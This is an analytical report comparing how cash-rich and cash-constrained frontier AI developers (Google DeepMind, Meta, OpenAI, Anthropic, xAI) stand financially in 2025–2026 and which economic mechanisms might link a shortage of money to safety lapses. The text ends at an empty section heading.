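# Does a shortage of money make AI developers less safe? Comparing cash-rich and cash-constrained companies

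## The companies compared and how their finances have changed

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. This work requires data centres full of specialised chips, which the five developers compared here have funded in different ways. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, the parent company of Google. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, develops its Muse models in-house. Advertising profits have paid for the AI work at both. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, made losses for years and relied on money from investors.

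One argument about AI safety is that a company at risk of running out of money cannot afford to hold back a product for further tests, while a company with a profitable parent can. If financial pressure does cause safety lapses, they should be more frequent at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI than at Google DeepMind and Meta, which is the prediction tested here. A single company should also lapse more often when it is short of money than when it has plenty.

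The prediction is about how often failures occur, so one serious failure at Google would not refute it, nor would one at OpenAI establish it. Failures also need to be counted relative to the number of models each developer releases. A developer that releases ten models in a year has more opportunities to skip a test than one that releases two, regardless of how much money either has.

### Terms used in the comparison

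In this report, a safety lapse is a broken safety commitment, a skipped or shortened test, a missing safety report, or a harmful incident that the developer could have prevented. Outsiders can spot many lapses by checking a developer's conduct against its own documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is published with a model and reports its safety tests. A simple count of lapses hides differences in severity, because it includes both a system card that appears three weeks late and an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers. A developer with a detailed framework also has more commitments it could break than a developer with a vague one.

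A cash-rich developer can pay for its AI work from its own or its parent's profits or reserves. A cash-constrained developer must keep raising outside money and would have to cut back if it could not. The last condition matters most, because selling shares does not by itself make a company cash-constrained. Companies with plenty of money also sell shares, sometimes simply because investors will pay a high price for them.

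Free cash flow is the cash a company takes in from its operations minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. Between July and September 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), so its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet still made a net profit of $26.2 billion in the same three months because the cash for a data centre goes out when the company builds it, but accountants deduct the cost from profit gradually over the years the company uses it.

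Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds its cash income over a period. Dividing a company's cash reserves by its burn gives a rough estimate of how long it could operate without new money. A company with $100 billion in reserves that burns $25 billion a year could operate for four years.

Researchers cannot deprive some AI companies of money while leaving similar ones well funded. The nearest substitute is a natural experiment, a comparison in which circumstances have assigned the supposed cause to some cases and not to others. This works only to the extent that the assignment is unrelated to the outcome. That is doubtful here because founders chose how to fund their companies, and people who choose differently about money may also differ about safety. Such a difference would be a confounder, something other than money that separates the groups and could itself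 produce the difference in safety. For example, many Anthropic employees joined for its safety mission, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), and that could keep lapses down however short of money the company was.

The small number of companies is also a problem, because five companies split into a pair and a trio in only ten ways. A permutation test checks how often a gap at least as large as the observed one appears when a researcher reassigns the group labels in every possible way. With ten possible assignments, even a perfect separation between the groups would occur by chance one time in ten. Comparisons over time instead use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other over the same period. If lapses rose by the same amount at every company, say because the models had grown more capable, the subtraction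 would remove that rise.

### Why the original grouping looked natural

The original grouping classes Google DeepMind and Meta as cash-rich and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as cash-constrained. In 2025 this division was clear from the companies' accounts. Alphabet's free cash flow in the third quarter of 2025 was $24.6 billion, and Meta's was $10.6 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026). Both companies could expand their AI work and still have cash left over.

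OpenAI, by contrast, lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $4.3 billion, according to reporting by The Information, a technology news site, cited in Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter*. The same article cites The Register's estimate that OpenAI lost roughly $11.5 billion in the following quarter. The Register based this on Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI, subtracted $3.1 billion from its own profit for its share of OpenAI's losses, and $3.1 billion divided by 0.27 is roughly $11.5 billion. The 27% dates from a restructuring that OpenAI completed after the quarter ended, so the estimate assumes that Microsoft's share of the losses was about the same before then.

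Anthropic was smaller but in a similar position. In the first half of 2025 it had revenue of $1.2 billion and an operating loss (the loss from running the business, before interest, tax and investment gains or losses) of $2.1 billion, and its operations used $1.5 billion in cash, according to Nolan. The business that now contains xAI and the social network X lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026). The investor Tunguz put its revenue for the year at $3.2 billion and its spending on buildings and equipment at $12.7 billion. Its loss was therefore twice its revenue, and that loss doesn't include most of its spending on data centres.

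In January 2026, *Facing $14B losses in 2026, OpenAI is now seeking $100B in funding* (Buntz, 2026) described internal OpenAI projections of a $14 billion loss for 2026 and cumulative losses of $115 billion through 2029, with profits only in the 2030s. A company with such a plan depends every year until then on investors' willingness to keep funding it.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, publicly made a version of the argument in the same month, just after OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT. "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue," he said, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *It's interesting they've gone for that so early*. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told Axios that he was "a little bit surprised" by how quickly OpenAI had moved. He said Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini assistant and felt no "immediate pressure" to rush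 the decision (Axios, *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads*, 2026). He also warned that advertising could damage users' trust in an assistant that should work for them.

Hassabis's reasoning resembles the claim about safety, that a company in need of revenue accepts a risk that a richer company can take time to consider. It is weak evidence for that claim, because he runs a direct competitor of OpenAI and was guessing at its motives, and because advertising in a chatbot is not a safety lapse. In the same interview he argued nearly the opposite about safety, saying that commercial pressure was driving the right sort of behaviour because business customers demand guarantees about safety, security and the handling of sensitive data.

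OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors at the time. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed advertising and other sources of revenue to put more people to work on ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook it on important benchmarks, Buntz wrote. Because the competition and the shortage of cash came together, it is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's haste was due to the shortage. OpenAI later went ahead with the advertisements and expected them to improve its margins, though the results were still unclear in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

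### Finances at the end of 2026

The figures in the table below vary in reliability. The firmest evidence about any of the loss-making developers comes from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought xAI in February 2026. The $6.4 billion loss above comes from SpaceX's 2025 accounts, which were audited before it sold shares to the public. The autumn results of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are quarterly figures, which auditors of listed companies in the United States normally review but do not fully audit. Alphabet's operating profit is calculated from the 31.8% operating margin reported in RTTNews's *Alphabet Q3 Profit Falls Despite 25% Revenue Growth; Cloud Revenue Doubles* (2026). SpaceX's figures in the table draw on KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report, and on onvista's *SpaceX schlägt Erwartungen und weist Milliarden-Gewinn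 aus* (2026). The size of its share sale is calculated from the number of shares and the expected price in SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026).

Anthropic's quarterly figures come from the documents for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, which Reuters reported on in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The final proceeds come from the company's closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). The figure for cash on hand is less direct because it comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing.

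OpenAI's figures have the weakest sourcing because it is a private company that files no public accounts, so journalists depend on investor documents and anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin) used documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. For the expected cash burn, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cited people familiar with the company's finances. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about that report (CNA, 2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reported the cash burn alongside a larger loss figure from the Financial Times and noted that The Next Web had not independently verified the numbers.

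Amounts are in billions of US dollars and refer to July–September 2026 unless the cell gives another date. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

| | Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 127.6 | — | 10 | 17.0 | 14.6, including 7.6 from the AI segment |
| Operating result | +40.6 | — | −10.9 adjusted; −13.5 with stock pay | −0.6 | AI segment alone: +0.4 |
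| Free cash flow or burn | −9.1 | −2.1 | Burn of 45 expected for all of 2026 | Operating cash flow of +3.9, January–June, before all spending on buildings and equipment | —; capital spending was 19.6 |
| Cash and securities held | 265.1 | 82.5 | — | About 131, before the November share sale | 15.9 on 31 March, before the June share sale |
| Debt | 28.7 of new notes in the quarter; total — | 80.9, long-term | — | — | 29.1 on 31 March |
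| Latest fundraising | Share offerings of 84.75 during 2026 | Up to 95 in shares, announced 26 October | 20 sought, still open on 2 December | 119.5 in shares, closed 20 November | About 75 in shares, June |
| Standing of the figures | Company results, not fully audited | Company results, not fully audited | Investor documents and unnamed sources | Company filing and announcement; cash from a blogger's reading | Company results and prospectus; only full-year accounts audited |
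| Sources | IBTimes UK, RTTNews, The Straits Times | The Straits Times | Jin, Dina, The Information | Khaleej Times, Nolan, Anthropic, Mowshowitz | KSL, onvista, Morningstar, SpaceX |

### Alphabet and Meta start to raise money

Alphabet's free cash flow fell by almost $34 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, when it was negative for the second quarter in a row. Spending on data centres caused most of the fall. Another part came from a one-time payment of $5.2 billion for a 2018 European Commission fine, without which free cash flow would have been about minus $3.9 billion. Analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Alphabet has told investors that its capital spending will rise significantly in 2027 from the $195 billion to $205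 billion it planned for 2026.

Alphabet is raising part of the money from investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentioned Google's plan to raise $80 billion at the start of June, and Alphabet later increased its share offerings to $84.75 billion. It receives the cash from these offerings in portions. In the third quarter, it received $12.4 billion from selling shares gradually on the stock market and borrowed another $28.7 billion.

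Alphabet is still not cash-constrained. At the third quarter's rate of outflow, its $265 billion in cash and securities would last more than seven years, and it could stop the outflow at any time by building fewer data centres. Its managers do feel pressure from shareholders, who sent the shares down by more than 10% in after-hours trading on the day of the results. But the original grouping was meant to capture the danger of running out of money, not the pressure to earn a return on a large investment.

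Meta's finances have changed more. Its free cash flow was minus $2.12 billion, the first negative figure in over a decade, and on 26 October 2026 it announced the largest share sale in its history, worth up to about $95 billion. It offered about $35 billion of common and preferred stock immediately. It planned to gradually sell up to another $60 billion once a new class of non-voting shares began trading, which it expected in the first quarter of 2027. The chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell Meta the equipment that the money pays for, showed interest in buying up to $5 billion of shares.

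The outflow is small compared with Meta's reserves. But the company's long-term debt of $80.9 billion nearly equals its $82.5 billion in cash and securities, and it has committed to about $825 billion of future spending, mostly on data centres and computing. Meta is still a rich company because its advertising income supports those commitments, but it can no longer pay for all of its AI plans from its own profits. Reuters described a wider shift among the large technology companies, which until recently paid for such investments with cash and now borrow and sell shares.

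### Anthropic's loss without a shortage

Anthropic's finances, by contrast, improved. Its revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than thirteen times that of the same period a year earlier, and for the first time its operations brought in more cash than they used. It also raised $65 billion from private investors in May. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit in the United States before selling shares to the public, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

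Early reports put the sale at $81.3 billion. The banks handling it then used their option to buy another 147 million shares at $83 each, bringing the public offering to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders received the rest. A group of technology companies also bought $26.0 billion of shares privately. In total, Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion before fees, in the largest stock-market debut on record.

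The same filing contained a net loss of $80.7 billion for six months, one of the largest any company has recorded. Most of it, $72.4 billion, relates to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 on a note that converts into shares worth $100, and the shares then rise to $400. The company now owes something worth $400, so its accountants record a loss of $300, although no cash has left the company. When the lender converts, the company hands over shares, and existing shareholders bear the loss because they own a smaller fraction of the business.

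The loss grew because investors thought Anthropic was worth more. Mowshowitz adds that the notes had effectively already converted, and he counts $141 billion raised over the company's life, with $131 billion still on hand before the IPO. If he is right, Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money in five years. Ranking the five developers by net loss would have made Anthropic look like the poorest in the same half-year that it stopped burning cash on its operations.

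The operating result is a better guide to how the business was doing. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, despite an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It made an operating loss again in the third quarter, of $567 million, as its computing costs rose by $5 billion. The filing also warns investors to expect continued losses. Anthropic's positive operating cash flow also excludes any spending on its own buildings and equipment.

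The larger worry is how much computing power Anthropic has promised to buy. Khaleej Times put these commitments at nearly $900 billion and Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion. Either figure is several times Anthropic's cash after the share sale. Anthropic is safe from a shortage for now, provided its revenue keeps growing, but with so much still to pay, it may feel pressure to sell.

### xAI disappears into SpaceX

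xAI no longer has finances of its own. In March 2025 it had bought X, the former Twitter, for $33 billion in shares, and its last fundraising as a separate company was a $20 billion round that included $2 billion from Tesla, Musk's car maker, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 2 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had acquired xAI. Investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to Profit's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026), which carried the Reuters report. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX confirmed the acquisition in public, but the two valuations came from people familiar with the matter, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

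xAI's new parent, SpaceX, was not rich in the way Alphabet is. Including xAI's results, SpaceX had a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.7 billion, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Its satellite internet service, Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion by Tunguz's count, but the AI business lost more than that. SpaceX's cash fell from $24.8 billion to $15.9 billion in the first three months of 2026. But in its June share sale, the company offered about 556 million new shares at $135 each, or roughly $75 billion in all, with the possibility of a further 83 million shares.

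By the third quarter the AI segment had gone from an operating loss of $1.3 billion to a profit of $431 million. The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion* described this as xAI's net income, which is misleading because the segment also includes X, a large data-centre business and the newly acquired programming tool Cursor, as Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* partly explains. Most of the segment's revenue came from renting computing capacity to other AI developers. These accounts don't show whether Grok on its own makes or loses money.

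SpaceX's spending has not slowed. It put $16.4 billion into buildings and equipment for AI in that quarter, more than the whole company's revenue. KSL reported that SpaceX expected capital spending to stay near the third quarter's $19.6 billion, but The Free Press Journal quoted SpaceX's finance chief as expecting $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. On 26 October SpaceX also arranged for an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo to buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX for total payments of about $40 billion. xAI now depends on a parent company with profits and publicly traded shares instead of its own fundraising rounds, but that parent also needs a great deal of money itself.

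### OpenAI's position

Two figures are in circulation for OpenAI's operating loss between July and September 2026, $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion, and they measure different things. OpenAI told investors that its adjusted operating margin was minus 109%, which on revenue of $10 billion gives the $10.9 billion. The Tribune's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses* accordingly calls it an adjusted loss. The Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion includes stock-based pay, the shares that a company gives its employees as part of their wages. Companies usually leave stock pay out of adjusted results because it costs no cash, so it very probably accounts for most or all of the $2.6 billion difference. (The $13.5 billion happens to match OpenAI's loss for the whole first half of 2025, which is a separate figure.)

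Jin compared OpenAI's adjusted quarterly loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes stock pay, with Anthropic's loss of $567 million, which includes it. With stock pay counted for both, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion and Anthropic lost $0.6 billion. Without it, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion and Anthropic made a profit of about $1.9 billion, if the 11% adjusted margin that Mowshowitz cites from Bloomberg is correct. The gap is more than $12 billion a quarter either way.

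The $45 billion OpenAI was expected to burn in 2026 was about 80% more than it had forecast, which implies an original forecast near $25 billion. It expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even though it expected revenue to triple from $35 billion to $105 billion. Dina reports that OpenAI had projected total negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 in a July presentation.

Investors had become harder to persuade. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. It then cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. In early December it was still trying to close the round and had given investors more time. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reports that some of them complained that they could not get a clear view of the company's accounts. In September OpenAI had told them that its annualised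 revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given a month before. OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and it has moved its stock-market listing to 2027.

OpenAI is finding money harder to get, but that does not mean it is about to run out. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports that the company raised $122 billion earlier in 2026. If all of that money arrived during the year, it would cover the expected burn of both 2026 and 2027, and about $77 billion would be left at the end of 2026, on top of whatever OpenAI held when the year began. Its cash balance is unconfirmed because it files no public accounts. The article concludes that OpenAI, at its present rate of loss, needs a constant inflow of capital from lenders,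 private investors or a listing. That is close to the definition of a cash-constrained developer, and OpenAI now fits it best of the five companies.

### What remains of the grouping

All five developers or their parents sold shares in 2026 or tried to, so raising outside money no longer distinguishes the cash-rich companies from the cash-constrained ones. They still differ in whether they would have to cut back if that money stopped, but the companies now divide differently. Alphabet could continue for years. Anthropic has about $250 billion after its share sale, if Mowshowitz's count is right, and could also continue for some time, though probably not on the scale of its computing contracts. OpenAI would have to shrink its plans once its reserves ran down. Meta and SpaceX have profitable businesses, but their AI programmes have grown too large for those businesses to support, so either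 company could reasonably be placed in either group.

The labels "cash-rich" and "cash-constrained" therefore need dates. In early 2025 Anthropic was burning cash and depended on its next funding round, so a safety lapse from that time counts as one by a cash-constrained company. A lapse in December 2026 does not, because the shortage had ended by then. The change is harder to date for xAI. The February merger gave it a parent with other income, SpaceX, but SpaceX's own reserves were shrinking until the share sale in June.

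## How a shortage of cash could change safety decisions

Safety testing takes money and time before a release, while the harm it might prevent comes later or not at all. Economists treat such choices as a trade-off between the cost of a precaution and the loss it makes less likely. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applies this approach to accidents in general, and adding one term to its basic equation is enough to account for a shortage of cash.

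Suppose a developer spends s dollars on safety before a release. The probability of a serious incident, p(s), falls as s rises, and an incident would cost the developer L dollars in damages and lost business. A developer with plenty of cash does best by minimizing s + p(s)L, so it keeps spending as long as another dollar reduces the expected loss, p(s)L, by more than a dollar.

A company short of cash has other urgent uses for that dollar. If it has to give up a project that would have returned $2 for every $1, each dollar of safety spending really costs it $2. The value of a dollar can be written as 1 + λ, where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is zero for a company with plenty of cash and 1 for the company in this example. The company now minimises (1 + λ)s + p(s)L, and it stops spending where

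−p′(s)L = 1 + λ

The left side is the expected loss that the last dollar of safety spending prevents. When λ is higher, that dollar must prevent a larger loss to be worth spending, so the company stops spending on safety sooner.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An incident would cost the company $1,000 million, and its probability is p(s) = 0.2e^(−0.05s), where s is safety spending in millions of dollars. Without any safety spending the probability is 20%, and each additional $1 million removes about 5% of the remaining probability.

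With λ = 0, the company spends about $46 million and the probability falls to 2%. With λ = 1, it spends about $32 million and the probability is 4%. In the second case, the company saves $14 million but its expected loss rises by $20 million, from $20 million to $40 million, so it has given up a precaution that was worth more than it cost.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) make the same argument about workplace injuries, which they found to be more frequent at companies with more debt. A company short of money may turn down even worthwhile projects, and safety spending is especially likely to be cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Serious accidents are also rare, so managers find it hard to show investors what the spending achieved.

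The example depends on cash being scarcer now than when the loss arrives. If the company were just as short of money when the incident happened, each dollar of the loss would also count as 1 + λ dollars. The two effects would cancel, and the company would still spend $46 million. A shortage should therefore weaken precautions against distant harms more than those against harms expected next month. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes the related point that companies may systematically spend too little on reducing risks whose consequences come long after the decision.

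A saving of $14 million would matter little to a developer that expects to burn $45 billion in a year, as OpenAI did in 2026. A shortage is more likely to affect the expensive parts of safety work, such as running experiments on chips that could be serving customers, or holding back a finished model for weeks while it earns nothing.

### Limited liability

A company cannot lose more than it has. Shavell calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it owes. In his example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. He also imagines an electric utility worth $200 million whose nuclear plant could do $1 billion of harm.

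Those are the right proportions for the invented developer. If it can lose only $200 million, it behaves as though L were $200 million. Even with λ = 0 it spends only about $14 million, and the probability of an incident rises to 10%. Its victims would go without $800 million of the $1,000 million it owed them. If the company is also short of cash, with λ = 1, it spends nothing and the probability stays at 20%. (Money spent on care is no longer there for a court to take, which Shavell leaves out of his main model. Including it raises the $14 million by only about half a million.)

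These figures are for strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company owes nothing if it has taken the care the law requires, so it has a stronger reason to be careful. If the law required the full $46 million of safety spending, a company with more than about $368 million to lose would comply, even if it could not pay for all the harm. The company with $200 million would still find it cheaper to spend $14 million and take the risk.

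A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance, because much of the premium would cover losses it would never have had to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a government might make insurance compulsory in such cases because premiums turn a possible later loss into a regular cost now. But Shavell warns that if insurers cannot observe how careful a company is, requiring full insurance removes the company's remaining reason to take care.

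*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the judgment-proof argument to young AI companies that offer legal help and have little money. The argument fits frontier developers less well, because a company can lose the value of its business as well as its cash. OpenAI was short of cash in late 2026 while seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company in that position has a high λ but also a lot to lose, and it could cover a $1 billion claim.

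A catastrophe, on the other hand, could cost more than anyone could pay. Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Liability therefore affects richer and poorer developers differently only for harms that one company could pay for and another could not. Even then, a parent company's wealth matters only if a court can make the parent pay. Shareholders, including parent companies, do not normally have to pay for the harm a company causes. Courts sometimes make an exception, known as piercing the corporate veil, which Shavell lists among the possible remedies.

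Limited liability can also make gambling attractive to a company's owners. Brander and Lewis argue in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* that debt gives a company reason to choose strategies that raise its returns in good times and lower them in bad times. Suppose a company with $200 million could release an untested model that is equally likely to earn it $400 million or cause $1 billion of harm. Counting everyone affected, the release loses $300 million on average. But the owners can lose only the company's $200 million, so they gain $100 million on average.

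### Reputation

A rich parent company usually has a larger business to protect. If an incident involving Gemini drove advertisers and cloud customers away from Google, Alphabet would lose more than a company that sold only AI models would. In the example, doubling L to $2,000 million raises safety spending to about $60 million and cuts the probability of an incident to 1%. The parent has this extra incentive only if customers hold it responsible for what its AI division does.

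The parent companies also have longer track records. Diamond's *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* found that reputation may at first do little to stop borrowers with short credit histories from taking excessive risks, but does more once they have built a good one. By analogy, Google should be more careful to protect its reputation than xAI. The analogy is loose, because a lender soon notices a missed repayment, while a skipped safety test may never become public.

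A good reputation is also worth less to a company that may not survive to profit from it. *How do firm financial conditions affect product quality and pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios) treats the choice of quality as a trade-off between cash now and revenue later, and finds that airlines' quality fell when they were in financial distress. *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) shows that debt can make a company's promise of high quality less believable, which reduces the company's value.

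However, Maksimovic and Titman find that debt may make a company's promise of quality more believable if its assets would sell well in a liquidation. A likely reason is that the proceeds would go to the lenders, so the owners have less to gain from cutting quality, profiting from the company's good name for a while and then selling what is left.

Meta and SpaceX own data centres that other companies would rent or buy, while Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for its computing infrastructure, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported. The argument is also about debt, and Meta was heavily in debt in late 2026 but not short of cash. The argument therefore doesn't clearly predict how cash-rich and cash-constrained companies would differ.

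### Dependence on investors

A company that must keep raising money has to persuade investors at every round. If investors see a delayed model as a sign of slow growth, they will offer less for the company's shares, which makes cash even scarcer. The delay then raises λ as well as s.

Investors and safety staff may also want different things from a developer. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said that Anthropic wanted investors' money for a race towards more autonomous systems, while admitting that safety might not keep up. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Axios suggested in June 2026 that this status could lead some investors to value the stock less. If so, a formal commitment to safety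 makes it more expensive for a company to raise money.

Mowshowitz thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. This is one blogger's reading of the filing's tone. If he is right, the pressure came from wanting to sell shares at a good price, since by his own count Anthropic already had plenty of cash, and pressure from investors can continue after a shortage of cash ends.

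### Why more money could make a company less careful

Jensen (1986) argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that spare cash weakens discipline. He defined free cash flow as the money left after a company has funded every project worth its cost, which is narrower than the accounting measure used for the five developers. Managers with such money tend to expand the company beyond its best size, because growth brings them power and higher pay. They can also expand without having to raise money from investors and justify their plans to them.

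Jensen's main example was the oil industry after 1973. Higher prices brought in large amounts of cash just as the industry needed to shrink. Managers kept spending heavily on exploration, even though the average return was below the cost of capital, and they bought companies in retailing and office equipment, industries they knew little about. Similarly, an AI developer with spare cash could start more projects than it can test properly, with no outside investor able to object.

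However, it is unclear whether wasting money makes a company less safe. Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledge that a lasting shortage of money might reduce injuries by forcing a company to run more efficiently. But the same pressure could lead an AI developer to cut safety researchers whose work brings in no revenue. Gertler and Hubbard object that heavy debt may be a blunt way to correct managers' incentives, because it can expose a company to financial distress.

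Jensen expected debt to matter less as a discipline for fast-growing companies with profitable projects and no spare cash, because they must regularly raise money from investors, who examine them each time. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing quickly and returning to investors in 2025, although it was less clear that their projects were profitable. How much this scrutiny helps safety depends on what investors ask about, and the complaints from OpenAI's investors in 2026 were about its accounts.

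Delay can also cost a successful company more than a struggling one. Suppose two developers each earn $1,000 million a month, and new models increase the first developer's revenue by 10% a month and the second's by 1%. Releasing the next model a month late costs the first roughly $100 million of the following month's revenue and the second roughly $10 million. These numbers are invented too, but real growth rates differ even more. In 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew more than thirteenfold in a year, while Alphabet's grew by 25%.

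In 2025, fast growth and a shortage of cash both put pressure on Anthropic not to delay releasing models. In 2026, rising revenue helped to end the shortage but also made each week of delay more expensive. Delay could also bring the shortage back. Anthropic told investors that many of its infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue depends largely on customer usage, so slower growth than expected could leave it struggling to pay its bills, NDTV Profit reported. The company also said that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and these financial concerns could influence those decisions.

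### Safety that customers pay for

Some safety work earns money. Businesses that build products on an AI model bear costs when the model is unsafe, so its developer can charge them more for a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses this mathematically and concludes that competition among those businesses generally leads to more investment in safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that enterprises want models that are easily controlled and understood, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Amodei has a commercial interest in this claim, as Hassabis did in his similar remark in Davos.

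Spending of this kind can bring in cash within months, while the company is still short of it. In the model, λ then raises the cost and the value of the return in the same proportion, so it does not affect the decision. A cash-constrained developer that depends on business customers might spend more on such work than a rich one with other sources of income.

Customers pay only for safety that benefits them, though. A bank may pay extra for a model that keeps its records confidential, but it gains little from a test of whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon. A shortage of cash could therefore shift safety spending towards work that customers will pay for, and lapses would then be most common in the tests that mainly protect other people.

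### Harm to outsiders

So far L has included only the developer's own losses. Suppose an incident also does $9,000 million of harm to other people, which the developer does not pay for. If everyone's losses are counted, the best level of safety spending is about $92 million, which reduces the probability of an incident to 0.2%. The cash-rich company still spends $46 million and the cash-constrained one $32 million. Ending the shortage would close less than a quarter of the gap between $32 million and $92 million.

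Some of the harm from a serious AI incident falls on the developer's competitors. Anthropic warned investors that an incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The developer responsible would bear only part of that damage, so it has too little reason to prevent such incidents.

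*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into discounting of future losses, harm to outsiders, and competition between developers. A shortage of cash works like heavier discounting, because it makes money today count for more than money later. The other two affect rich developers as well. The *International AI Safety Report* predicted that companies in highly competitive markets would spend too little on safety, but added that concern for reputation might offset this. It also noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

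### What each mechanism predicts

A difference between the two groups in 2025 could not by itself show that scarce cash was the cause, because fast growth and dependence on investors could produce much the same difference. Safety work also costs money, so a developer may look poorer because it is careful. Changes within one company are a better way to distinguish between these explanations. If scarce cash was the cause, Anthropic should have had fewer lapses per release once its shortage ended. If the cost of delay mattered more, its record should have stayed the same or become worse.

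The table gives the predictions for lapses per model released, with everything else equal.

| Mechanism | Cash-rich developers | Cash-constrained developers | A company whose shortage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce cash | Fewer lapses | More, especially in precautions against distant harms | Fewer |
| Limited liability | Fewer, for harms they could pay for | More, for harms greater than the company's total worth | Fewer as its worth grows; no change for catastrophes |
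| A parent's business to protect | Fewer, if customers blame the parent | More | Fewer if it joins a large parent, as xAI did |
| Debt and reputation for quality | Depends on debt and on what the assets would sell for | Depends on the same things | Fewer if it repays debt and its assets would sell badly |
| Dependence on investors | Fewer | More, especially around fundraising | Fewer, unless new shareholders also press for growth |
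| Spare cash and weak discipline | More | Fewer | More |
| Cost of delay | More where revenue grows fast | More where revenue grows fast | More if rising sales ended the shortage; no change if a share sale did |
| Customers' trust | Fewer of the failures that customers notice, where they depend on business customers | The same, perhaps more strongly | Little change |
| Harm to outsiders | Too little safety spending | Too little safety spending | No change |

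## What studies of other industries found about cash and safety

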